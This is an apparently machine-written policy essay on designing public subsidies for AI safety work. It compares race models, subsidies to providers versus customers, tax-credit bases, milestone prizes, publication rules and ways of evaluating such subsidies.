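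The ranking is plausible for the same reason that a threshold can outperform a matching grant at a single firm, and the race adds another reason. A developer subsidized for safety research can do the extra research and then offset part of the safety gain by building a more powerful model. If it must reach a certain *s*, it has to make up for any danger that the extra performance creates. A threshold for safety spending would lack this advantage, because a developer could meet it and still spend more on performance.

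The certified safety level has to be the level a developer will reach after it receives the subsidy. If the government picked the developer that was safest before the subsidy, the money could lead that developer to race harder, and unsubsidized rivals might respond by taking more risks.

Developers might even welcome a penalty that applies to all of them. Each might be willing to take more care if it knew the others would too, but fear losing the race if it did so alone. Such a penalty removes that fear and requires no subsidy. However, a government can impose it only on developers within its reach. Any outside can race as before, which gives the others less reason to support the penalty.

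### When more safety work leaves the speed unchanged

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose their spending once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) follows three companies over time, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a company that moves more slowly knows more about safety by the time it reaches a dangerous level of capability.

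In Gan's main example, racing companies cover this distance in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common rule that slowed them all to the pace that was best for them as a group would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. On these numbers, a subsidy that multiplied the safety share by five would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than a third as much as the common rule would.

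The size of the gap depends heavily on how Gan models learning. In the model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Multiplying the share by five therefore speeds up learning by only about 62%. If extra money sped up safety research more than this, the subsidy would look better. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative, not estimates.

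Public money might help AI companies slow down by speeding up safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can pause to let safety research catch up. When neither company leads, both may pause as long as their AI is not too far ahead of safety research, but beyond that point they race. Faster safety progress makes pausing easier to sustain. But even if safety progresses almost as fast as the companies can develop AI, each may still race if it expects the other to. Subsidising safety research that both companies can use could therefore make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but it would not replace the agreement.

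### Rewards and sanctions

Instead of subsidising safe behaviour, a government could punish unsafe behaviour. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two policies in a modelled race between careful and reckless teams. Careful teams pay for safety precautions. Reckless teams skip them and move faster, but may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whichever approach has been more successful.

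Suppose reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If the prize is large, two reckless teams do better on average than two careful ones when the probability of disaster is below about 33%, the point at which 1.5 × (1 − the probability of disaster) equals 1. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would do better if both were careful, but recklessness spreads because a careful team loses the prize to a reckless one. Above 78%, recklessness is so dangerous that teams become careful without any incentive.

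Incentives are useful mainly when the risk is between 33% and 78%. In that range, sanctions that slow down reckless teams usually work at least as well as rewards that speed up careful ones. Rewards work better only if the team giving them loses a lot of its own speed but adds much more to another's, for example if it gives up 1.5 units to add 3. Below 33%, strong sanctions discourage fast development that would have left the teams better off, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the size of the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be better when it is clearly high.

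The case for rewards depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys the reckless team's gains but harms nobody else. This assumption fits AI poorly. If outsiders bear much of the harm, a risk worth taking for the teams may not be worth taking for society. Sanctions then do damage over a narrower range, and rewards lose some of their advantage.

The rewards also differ from public subsidies. Jensen and colleagues describe the paper as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but in the model rival teams reward and punish one another, which slows down the team that does it. Teams that give rewards therefore always do worse than careful teams that only receive them, and they remain rare. A government isn't in the race, so it could reward careful teams for much longer without falling behind, although taxpayers would bear the cost. It could, for example, give computing power to developers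 that pass a safety test. Such a reward could increase the risk if speed is dangerous even when the company is careful, as in Gan's model. Han and colleagues' model assumes that a careful team's extra speed is harmless.

### Subsidising the provider or its customers

Frontier developers compete with one another, but they also sell access to their models to firms that adapt them, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. Both the developer and the agency can train the model to avoid giving bad advice. In Tsoy's model of this supply chain, the provider chooses how much safety training to do, and each customer then tops it up to a target level,

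*k* = (*βbA* ÷ *λ*)^(1 ÷ (1 + *β*))

*β* is now the learning rate, or how quickly accidents become rarer with more training, and *A* is now how strongly the customer's profit depends on its costs. The cost of accidents for a model with little safety training is *b*, and the cost of a unit of training for the customer is *λ*.

If a subsidy halves *λ*, the target rises by a factor of 2^(1 ÷ (1 + *β*)), which is about 1.59 if *β* is 0.5. For a customer that does all the training itself, this means a price elasticity of 0.67 and an additionality ratio of 0.74.

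Suppose a customer's target is 100 units of training, the provider's work is worth 40, and the customer does the other 60. If the government subsidises the provider so that its work is worth 60, the customer does only 40, and the model is no safer. The subsidy replaces some of the customer's own spending, and the customer and the provider share the savings through the fee they negotiate.

If the government instead halves the customer's cost of training, the target rises to 159. The provider then cuts its own work, because each unit it does now saves the customer less money. In Tsoy's model, the provider's contribution could fall from 40 units to 20, leaving the customer to do 139. The customer would record a rise of 79 units, but total training would rise by only 59.

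The advice changes if the provider does more than its customers want. Suppose the provider's work is worth 120 units and a customer's target is only 75, so the customer does no training of its own. A subsidy that halved the customer's cost would raise its target to 119, which is still below 120, so it would still do no training. A subsidy to the provider would make the model safer. This is more likely when a provider has many customers, because it can train the model once for all of them.

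A government could therefore first find out whether customers do any safety training of their own. It should subsidise the customers if they do, and the provider otherwise. Subsidising the provider can still save money when customers do their own training, since ten customers may otherwise each do work that the provider could do once. But this would make safety cheaper without better protecting the model's users.

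Subsidy conditions on customers might reduce total safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a minimum safety level for customers that adapt a provider's model. Suppose that without a rule, the provider does 60 units of safety work and its customer adds 40. If the law then requires the customer to bring the total to 90, the provider may do only 30 because the customer must do the rest. Total safety falls from 100 to 90. This can happen only if the minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without it, and it does not happen if the rule applies only to the provider.

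Tsoy finds no such fall, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition and bargaining between firms. Neither paper tests a subsidy paid only to firms that meet a safety standard. But if Laufer and colleagues are right, subsidizing customers that meet an easy standard could also let the provider cut back on safety. In their model, a higher standard, or separate standards for the provider and the customer, would avoid this problem unless the standards were so strict that one of them left the market.

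Tsoy's model covers only common failures that become rarer with more training, so the 1.59 factor should not be applied to catastrophes. Customers do safety training because accidents cost them money, but a customer such as a travel agency has almost no commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe that could begin with any of a provider's thousands of customers. Its target for that kind of work is close to zero and would remain so after a 59% increase.

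### What it would take to test the models

*θ* is the most useful number to estimate, since it determines whether general support for computing makes developers safer. A developer could train models of several sizes with the same amount of safety work and count how often each one fails. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they got larger, which would suggest a low *θ*.

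That evidence may be too favourable, because many safety benchmarks partly measure general capability. As models improve, common failures may also become rarer while the most serious ones become more likely. Developers can estimate *θ* for chatbots' everyday mistakes by counting rude or false answers in thousands of conversations. That estimate may be wrong for catastrophes, which developers cannot count this way and which matter most in the race models.

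The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, not with a product that had already won its market. This is a little evidence for the assumption that any developer can do harm during the race. If so, a subsidy that favours the cautious developer is riskier than it would be if only the winner could cause a disaster.

Rivals' responses are harder to measure, because there are only a few frontier developers and each one's plans depend on the others'. An evaluator could at least record whether rivals moved releases earlier or shortened tests after one developer received a subsidy, though many other events could explain such changes.

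Tsoy's model is much easier to test. A large provider has thousands of customers, enough to allocate a subsidy for safety training by lottery and compare accidents between customers who receive it and those who don't. If the subsidised customers did more training of their own and had fewer accidents, subsidising customers would be worthwhile. The provider would have to keep its own safety training unchanged for everyone during the trial, because the comparison would not detect a cut that affected both groups.

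## Designing a safety subsidy for AI developers

Governments subsidise AI developers, mostly through tax relief and computing power that a company can use for any kind of research. They also fund safety research, but usually at universities and non-profits. None of the main proposals to pay developers for safety work has become law.

### The support that exists

American developers can claim a tax credit for R&D. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the credit is worth up to 20% of eligible research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method, and small start-ups can use it to reduce their payroll taxes. A July 2025 budget law also lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. BioWorld reports that businesses grossing $31 million a year or less can apply this change retroactively from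 2022.

None of this relief depends on safety, and it may soon cover more of developers' spending. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to change a rule that denies the R&D credit for a rented computer if the company renting it is its "primary user". The Bloomberg Tax column *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) argues that the rule is out of date, because companies now rent capacity in a data centre, not a particular machine, and may need to reserve that capacity for security reasons. If the Treasury agrees, a developer will receive the same credit whether it uses a rented chip to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train a stronger one.

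Many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would let data centres keep tax benefits only if they met efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would turn untargeted support into a threshold-conditioned subsidy, though the standards do not concern dangerous models. A legislature could attach a safety condition in the same way without spending new money. Voters might support this, since they approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the November elections.

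The European Union's programmes had a similar gap when Rehse and colleagues reviewed them in December 2024. The EU's "Large AI Grand Challenge", for example, did not focus on safety or fund start-ups seeking fundamental progress on it.

The clearest example of public money for AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It is run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects, or about £450,000 per project. The recipients include a non-profit that is designing an AI system with less capacity to act on its own, and economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. The institute planned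 a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow. ARIA, a British public agency, also funds outside teams, listed in its *Funded projects*, to work on mathematical methods of checking that AI is safe.

AI developers provide some of the money for the Alignment Project, a public fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gift raised OpenAI's total safety spending or replaced other safety spending in its budget.

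Chip makers have also begun to contribute to safety research. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a five-year pledge of computing power, which cloud companies not yet named will provide. The pledge would average about $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's whole budget, but researchers would receive it as computing time, which they can't use to pay salaries.

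### Three proposals for new money

In March 2025 the advocacy group ARI began asking Republicans in Congress to put a 25% tax credit for AI safety and security research into their budget bill, as Axios reported. The law that passed in July restored the general deduction for research but did not include a safety credit.

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader tax package, with a credit for safety research and tax incentives for buyers of secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Eyal and Arbel's earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties. Rehse and colleagues at the German research institute ZEW propose milestone payments instead. The table's details on the tax package's proof, publication and duration come from Arbel's essay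 on the subject.

| | ARI | Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | Rehse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Frontier developers | Developers, and buyers of certified AI products | The first firm, university or other institution to reach a milestone |
| What earns it | Spending in eight research areas | Safety research, or buying a certified product | A measured level of safety and general performance |
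| How much | 25% of the spending | A share of the spending or price | A sum announced in advance |
| Proof | Tax records and published research | Attestation and audits | Attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave |
| Publication | Required, with redactions for security | Patented methods licensed at modest royalties | Possible open-source requirement |
| Duration | Ten years | Adjustable as AI advances | Until somebody reaches the milestone |

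### Whom to pay

Haykel writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that ARI chose to pay frontier developers because they have the money, the expertise and the best access to the most advanced models. Having money is a poor reason for a subsidy, but access is a better one, because an outside team can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it similarly argued that developers were best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders could pursue ideas that didn't fit any company's plans.

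Outside researchers seem to be short of money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60. Many of the rejected applications may have been poor, but the institute considered 101 applications good enough to request a full proposal, and about 41 of those got nothing. A public fund could therefore have paid for more research without persuading any company to change its priorities.

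A third possibility is to pay the people who check developers' work. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* asks Congress to fund assurance science (research into how to find and control an AI system's risks), starting by passing the Reliable AI Research Act. It notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has already announced such a programme, called AI Forge. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would increase demand for this work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the bill would let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies. If developers choose and pay these organisations, an assessor that fails a model may lose a customer. Public funding for test methods and assessor training would not remove this conflict of interest, but it would leave assessors with fewer costs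 to recover from the companies they inspect.

Arbel would also subsidize buyers. A business that used a certified AI model might get a tax credit for 10% of what it spent on tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge. The credit would influence foreign developers that American tax law can't reach, just as American tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign theirs. But if a developer sold $10 billion of certified AI services a year, the credit would cost the public $1 billion, and none of that money would have to go to safety work. The developer would spend only as much on certification as the extra sales were worth. If all its main rivals also obtained certificates, none would gain an advantage, and the credit would become a general subsidy for using AI. Giving certified developers priority in government contracts, which Arbel also suggests, would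 cost much less because the government would be buying AI services anyway.

A government should be wary of choosing one developer to subsidize, whichever group it pays. Jensen and colleagues found in their model of the race that helping a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often do harm. A credit that any developer can claim avoids the need to choose one.

### Which work should qualify

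ARI's eight areas are AI governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Several of them have commercial value. Customers want an assistant that works well with people, and privacy law already obliges companies to protect data. The governance area includes risk-management frameworks, and ARI's credit requires every recipient to maintain a public one, so the credit could pay a quarter of the cost of meeting its own conditions.

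A subsidy with a wide scope leaves less money for the work that developers neglect most. Suppose that a developer spends a total of $500 million a year across all eight areas, including $100 million on preventing catastrophes, and that the price elasticity is 0.5 for every kind of work. A 25% credit on everything would raise its safety spending by $77 million and cost the public $144 million. Only $15 million of the increase would go to preventing catastrophes. For the same $144 million, the government could offer a credit of about 74% on that work alone, which would raise spending on it by $95 million.

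Nobody has measured this elasticity for any AI developer, and it might not hold for such a large price cut. A 74% credit would also make relabelling almost three times as rewarding as a 25% credit would. A narrow scope is therefore worthwhile only if inspectors can recognise the qualifying work. They might most easily recognise exploratory research, such as a new method of detecting deception, for which Trout also sees the best case for public grants.

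### The base of the credit

The $500 million developer would have spent most of the money without a credit, so the public cost depends heavily on the base, the spending that earns no credit.

Without a subsidy, the developer spends $500 million a year on safety. A 25% credit lowers the price of safety to 75 cents per dollar, and with an elasticity of 0.5, spending rises to 500 × 0.75^(−0.5), or $577 million. If all of that spending earns the credit, the public pays 25% of it, or $144 million. If only spending above a fixed base of $500 million earns the credit, the next dollar of safety still costs the developer 75 cents, so it still spends $577 million, but the public pays only 25% of the additional $77 million, or $19 million.

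Many people would choose last year's spending as the base, since it needs no estimate and stays up to date. It almost destroys the incentive. If the developer spends another dollar this year, it earns 25 cents, but next year's base is a dollar higher and next year's credit 25 cents lower. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today. The true rate of the credit is

0.25 − 0.25 ÷ 1.1 = 0.023

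or 2.3%. The developer would raise its spending by about $6 million and stay there.

| What earns the 25% credit | Extra safety spending a year | Public cost a year | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $77 million | $144 million | 0.54 |
| Spending above a fixed $500 million | $77 million | $19 million | 4 |
| Spending above last year's | $6 million | $1.4 million in the first year, then nothing | High, but on a tiny increase |
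| All safety spending, if it exceeds last year's | $77 million | $144 million | 0.54 |

America's general R&D credit has a milder form of the same defect. Under the simpler method, firms earn a 14% credit on spending above half the average of the previous three years' spending, so an extra dollar of research this year reduces the credit a little in each of the next three. At a 10% discount rate, the 14% credit is worth about 8%.

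The last row of the table shows ARI's rule, under which investments "must exceed previous year's baseline spending". This could mean either that only the excess earns the credit or that a developer must exceed last year's spending to qualify. Haykel uses the second meaning in an example where a company called Matrix spends $40 million on eligible research and receives a 25% credit on the whole amount, or $10 million. Haykel says that the requirement directs the money to new investment instead of existing investment. But if Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would still receive the full $10 million, although its spending rose by only $1 million.

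ARI's rule avoids the 2.3% problem. A developer that has reached $577 million can qualify again by spending a few dollars more each year, and inflation alone will usually raise its spending by that much. The rule most affects a developer that was about to cut spending. If it spent $500 million last year and planned to spend $400 million this year, it would save money by spending just over $500 million instead, because the credit would reduce its own cost to $375 million, and the ratio would be 0.8.

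Haykel's example is also unclear about whether the $10 million is a tax credit or an exemption, and this ambiguity has larger consequences. He calls the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from America's 21% corporate tax would cut the bill by only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the eligible spending. At that rate, the $500 million developer would raise its safety spending by $14 million instead of $77 million.

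Haykel also suggests that developers running at a loss, which owe no tax, could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company.

A fixed base works best in the table, but it is hard to set. If the government sets it at $500 million for a developer that planned to spend only $400 million, the developer would have to spend another $100 million before it received any credit, and would probably ignore the scheme. If the base is too low, the credit pays for work the developer would have done anyway. In a growing industry, a fixed base would soon become too low. If a developer's planned spending started at $500 million and rose by 20% a year, it would reach $1.24 billion after five years, and a credit with a base of $500 million would then have a ratio of only 0.82.

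The base could instead rise each year with the average safety spending of all frontier developers. With five companies of equal weight, an extra dollar from one would raise its own base the next year by only 20 cents, and the true rate of the credit would be about 20%. This base would keep most of the incentive and follow the industry's growth. However, a developer's rivals could reduce its credit by spending more on safety than it did.

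A developer that knew the base year in advance could underreport its safety spending for that year. Understating the base by $50 million would bring in another $12.5 million a year for as long as the credit lasted. The government should therefore use years that ended before it announced the scheme and have auditors check the spending reported for them.

### What counts as proof

A tax credit rewards spending, so the tax authority has to decide which spending was for safety. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed Eyal and Arbel's draft, says they would start with broad categories that an official can verify, such as staff training and tests against attackers, and refine them as the field develops. Eyal and Arbel fear that waiting for perfect measures would let developers keep favouring capability. Narotzki adds that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims that spending was for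 safety.

Rehse and colleagues want to pay for results, so that officials don't have to separate safety spending from other spending in a developer's accounts. For example, the first developer whose model reached a set level of factual accuracy would receive a sum announced in advance. The others could compete for the next milestone. Independent testers would try to make the model misbehave, and other people would judge whether they had succeeded. Using several groups of testers with different methods should make it harder for a developer to train its model for one known test. The model would also have to perform well in general, so that a developer couldn't win with a useless model that refused every request.

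Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring general performance with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one. They think it would be hard to cheat. But a developer that can enter many unreleased versions and publish only the best result will tend to rank too high, even if every vote is honest. A funder would have to make developers name one version before the test and keep the safety questions secret until the test began.

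The size of the reward is hard to set because only the winner is paid. Suppose three developers would each have to spend $60 million and have an equal chance of coming first. If the safer model would earn them nothing, none will enter for a reward of less than $180 million. If it would bring each of them $40 million in sales, whoever came first, a reward of $60 million is enough, because each developer expects $20 million from the reward on top of its sales. The three then spend $180 million in total for a $60 million reward, so the additionality ratio is 3. Milestone payments can therefore be much smaller for work that nearly pays for itself than for work that has no customers.

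Developers know how large a reward they would need to compete, but they have reason to exaggerate it. Rehse and colleagues propose asking a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for some specialised AI chips. Each would then be offered chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its needs would probably be matched with one that needed more chips and valued them more highly, so it would be offered a higher price. The method works only if developers understand it and do not agree on their answers in advance. A handful of frontier developers could collude fairly easily, so the method suits a competition that also attracts many smaller teams.

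Another approach is to make a developer lose money if its model does harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period without safety problems. With a deposit of $1 billion, safety work that cut the chance of losing it from 5% to 3% would be worth $20 million to the developer, however it achieved the reduction. Taking back earlier tax credits, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, works in the same way but gives a weaker incentive. If the developer had received $144 million in credits, the same safety work would be worth less than $3 million to it. Both penalties also give developers a reason to hide failures, so enforcing either one would require investigators who do not depend on the company's own reports. Neither would do much about a disaster that might come only after the deposit had been returned.

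### Publication and duration

Other developers gain from subsidised research only if they can learn about it, so ARI would require recipients to publish their findings. This would also let outsiders judge whether the money had paid for serious work. But publication makes research less valuable to the company that does it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would bring the developer $9 million if it kept the results secret, or $6 million if it published them. A 25% credit lowers the cost to $7.5 million, so the developer would go ahead only if it could keep the results secret.

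Arbel's alternative is a patent that the developer must license to anyone at a modest royalty. If royalties brought in another $2 million, the project would be worth $8 million to the developer and would go ahead. Such a patent suits an invention, like a new training method, better than a discovery that a common method is unsafe, because nobody would pay to license that discovery.

ARI allows developers to redact findings that would help attackers. A developer could use that exception to hold back whatever its rivals would find most useful. The government could require the developer to give the full text to an official reviewer with the necessary security clearance before withholding a result from the public.

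ARI's ten-year limit would give companies time to hire and train researchers, but the work that needs support in AI could change within two or three years. The orphan drug credit shows that a subsidy can lose its effect while its rules stay the same. Arbel suggests that policymakers expand or cut support as AI capabilities advance. A law could allow this without discouraging long projects by guaranteeing the credit for work already under way and letting officials revise the list of eligible work every two years.

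The end date also matters if the base is the previous year's spending. The true rate is then 2.3% in every year except the final one, when it jumps to 25% because extra spending no longer reduces a later credit. Developers would have a good reason to put off safety work until that year.

### Paying for what firms owe the public

Some people will object to paying a rich company to stop endangering others. A chemical plant has to treat its waste at its own expense, and by the same principle AI developers would pay for their own precautions. The government could set a minimum safety standard instead of offering a subsidy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes proposals that would require developers to devote a set share of their computing power to safety research, and discusses whether that power should come from customers or from capability research. One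 developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a company like that would have plenty of computing power to reallocate. Tsoy's model also supports rules up to a point. A minimum safety level raises safety investment in the model, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

Arbel replies that American politicians had little interest in mandates when he wrote in April 2026, and that subsidies could make mandates easier to introduce later. If subsidised research established a good method of testing, a court could treat a developer that ignored it as negligent. His political argument is now somewhat weaker, because the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and Crowell & Moring expect the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for rules on frontier models.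 But the president is a Republican, so it is uncertain what will pass.

The objection is strongest for routine work. A developer that releases a model should pay to test it, just as a drug company pays for its own quality control. But it doesn't owe its rivals free research, so if the government wants research that every developer can use, it will probably have to pay for some of it. Limiting a subsidy to published, exploratory work therefore weakens the objection.

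### Work that the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and testing, and California's law makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would replace the three state laws with federal duties to publish information about models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. As with compulsory safety equipment, a subsidy for legally required work would mostly refund costs that developers already had to bear.

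These laws have also made one of ARI's conditions, publishing a safety framework, less useful. In 2025, it might have persuaded a developer without a framework to publish one, although Haykel noted at the time that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had them. A large developer covered by California's law now meets the condition by obeying the law.

The simplest solution is to copy Italy's rule for workplace grants, which excludes anything needed to reach the legal minimum. If the law requires 10 kinds of test and a developer carries out 15, only the extra five would qualify. The government would have to revise the list of eligible tests whenever the law changed. Vague laws would cause disputes. If the law required developers to "manage" severe risks, a developer could argue that almost any research went beyond that duty, and a strict official could argue that none did.

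EU law also has a general test of additionality. Governments may give aid to a firm only if, among other conditions, the aid changes what the firm does, which lawyers call an incentive effect. The General Block Exemption Regulation of 2014 lets governments grant many kinds of aid without asking the European Commission first, but a firm must normally apply before it starts the work. For one-off aid to a large company, officials must also check that the aid will materially increase the project's scope, spending or speed.

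The ordinary rule would stop a government from refunding tests that a developer had already begun, but the developer could still apply for a subsidy for tests it had planned for next month. The rule is weaker still for tax credits that every eligible firm receives automatically, because the scheme usually only has to be in force before the work starts. The stricter check for large companies addresses the right question, but officials have to rely on documents that the company supplies. The audited base of a well-designed credit would provide better evidence.

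### Small sums and large companies

A subsidy could also be too small to matter. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. At 50 times, the developer with a $500 million safety budget would spend $25 billion on capability, and an extra $77 million for safety would raise its safety spending from 2% to only 2.3% of its capability spending. Arbel would reply that a credit only has to influence whether the next team of engineers works on safety or capability.

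An extra $77 million from one company in one year would hardly change the balance between safety and capability, but it is more than twice the total budget of the Alignment Project. How much it achieved would depend on what had been holding the research back. If the company had good projects waiting, it could start them. If it was short of people who could do the work, it might have to hire them from the outside groups that public funds support, in which case total safety research would rise by much less than $77 million.

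A subsidy could also strengthen the companies that already lead. Haykel's version is open only to developers of frontier models that have safety research programmes, which excludes most start-ups. A credit that only reduces tax favours profitable companies, though cash refunds would help with this. Milestone payments favour companies that can afford to work for a year or two before they are paid, and to risk not being paid at all. Small payments for early milestones would help the others.

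A higher credit rate on the first few million dollars above the base would help small developers, and the credit would still reward large ones for spending more on safety, provided that the ordinary rate continued beyond that amount. A cap on what each company can receive would make the credit act like a cash grant at large developers, because a firm that has reached the ceiling of any match gets nothing more for additional spending.

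### Building in an evaluation

Some tax bills already require a later review. One would give small businesses a 10% credit for research on reducing the harm from fentanyl and certain other drugs (congress.wiki, 2025). After five years, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, would report how much credit firms had used and what kinds of research it had supported. The report would not show how much of that research firms would have done without the credit. Measuring that requires the law to set up a comparison before the first payment.

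The grant funds could start at once, because they already rank their applicants. The Alignment Project could follow the roughly 41 teams whose full proposals it rejected and ask them two years later whether they had done the research anyway with other money. If 80% of the funded teams and 50% of the rejected teams had completed their projects, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The funded teams would tend to have better proposals, so the fund should also separately compare teams that scored just above and just below the cut-off, though there would be fewer of them.

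For small AI companies, a government could run the same three-way trial that would suit workplace grants. It could randomly divide 150 eligible applicants into three groups of 50, giving each company in the first group £200,000 earmarked for safety, each in the second the same sum in unrestricted cash, and those in the third nothing until the trial ends. The grants to the first two groups would cost £20 million, less than the Alignment Project has raised. If firms' safety spending typically varied by about £200,000 for other reasons, the trial could measure the difference between the additionality ratios of earmarked and cash grants to within about 0.4 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the 0.1 that theory predicts for cash from the 1 of a good matching grant.

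A trial this large is impossible with frontier developers, but a staggered start could still provide some evidence. With five developers, the government could randomly choose the order in which they start receiving the subsidy, with one starting every six months. If each developer's safety spending rose when its turn came, and no other order fitted the data as well, the probability of such a match by chance would be 1 in 120, because there are 120 possible orders. Six months is short enough to limit the competitive advantage of starting first, but may be too short for a company to hire anyone. A developer waiting for its turn might also postpone safety work, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it was.

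A tax credit normally has to apply to every company at the same time, so the government could stagger the kinds of work it covers instead of the companies. If it drew lots to choose four of ARI's eight areas for the first two years and added the others later, every developer would have some eligible areas and some not yet eligible. If spending rose only in the eligible areas while total safety spending stayed flat, developers would have moved their safety money between areas without adding any.

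All of these designs need auditors to record each company's total safety spending before the subsidy starts and to keep using the same definition afterwards. For frontier AI, auditors should also record how long developers test each model before release, including developers that have not yet received the subsidy, and have outsiders run the same secret safety tests on every model. The law should specify in advance what result would end the subsidy, because companies that receive the money will lobby to keep it, as the biotechnology industry did when Congress tried to abolish the orphan drug credit.
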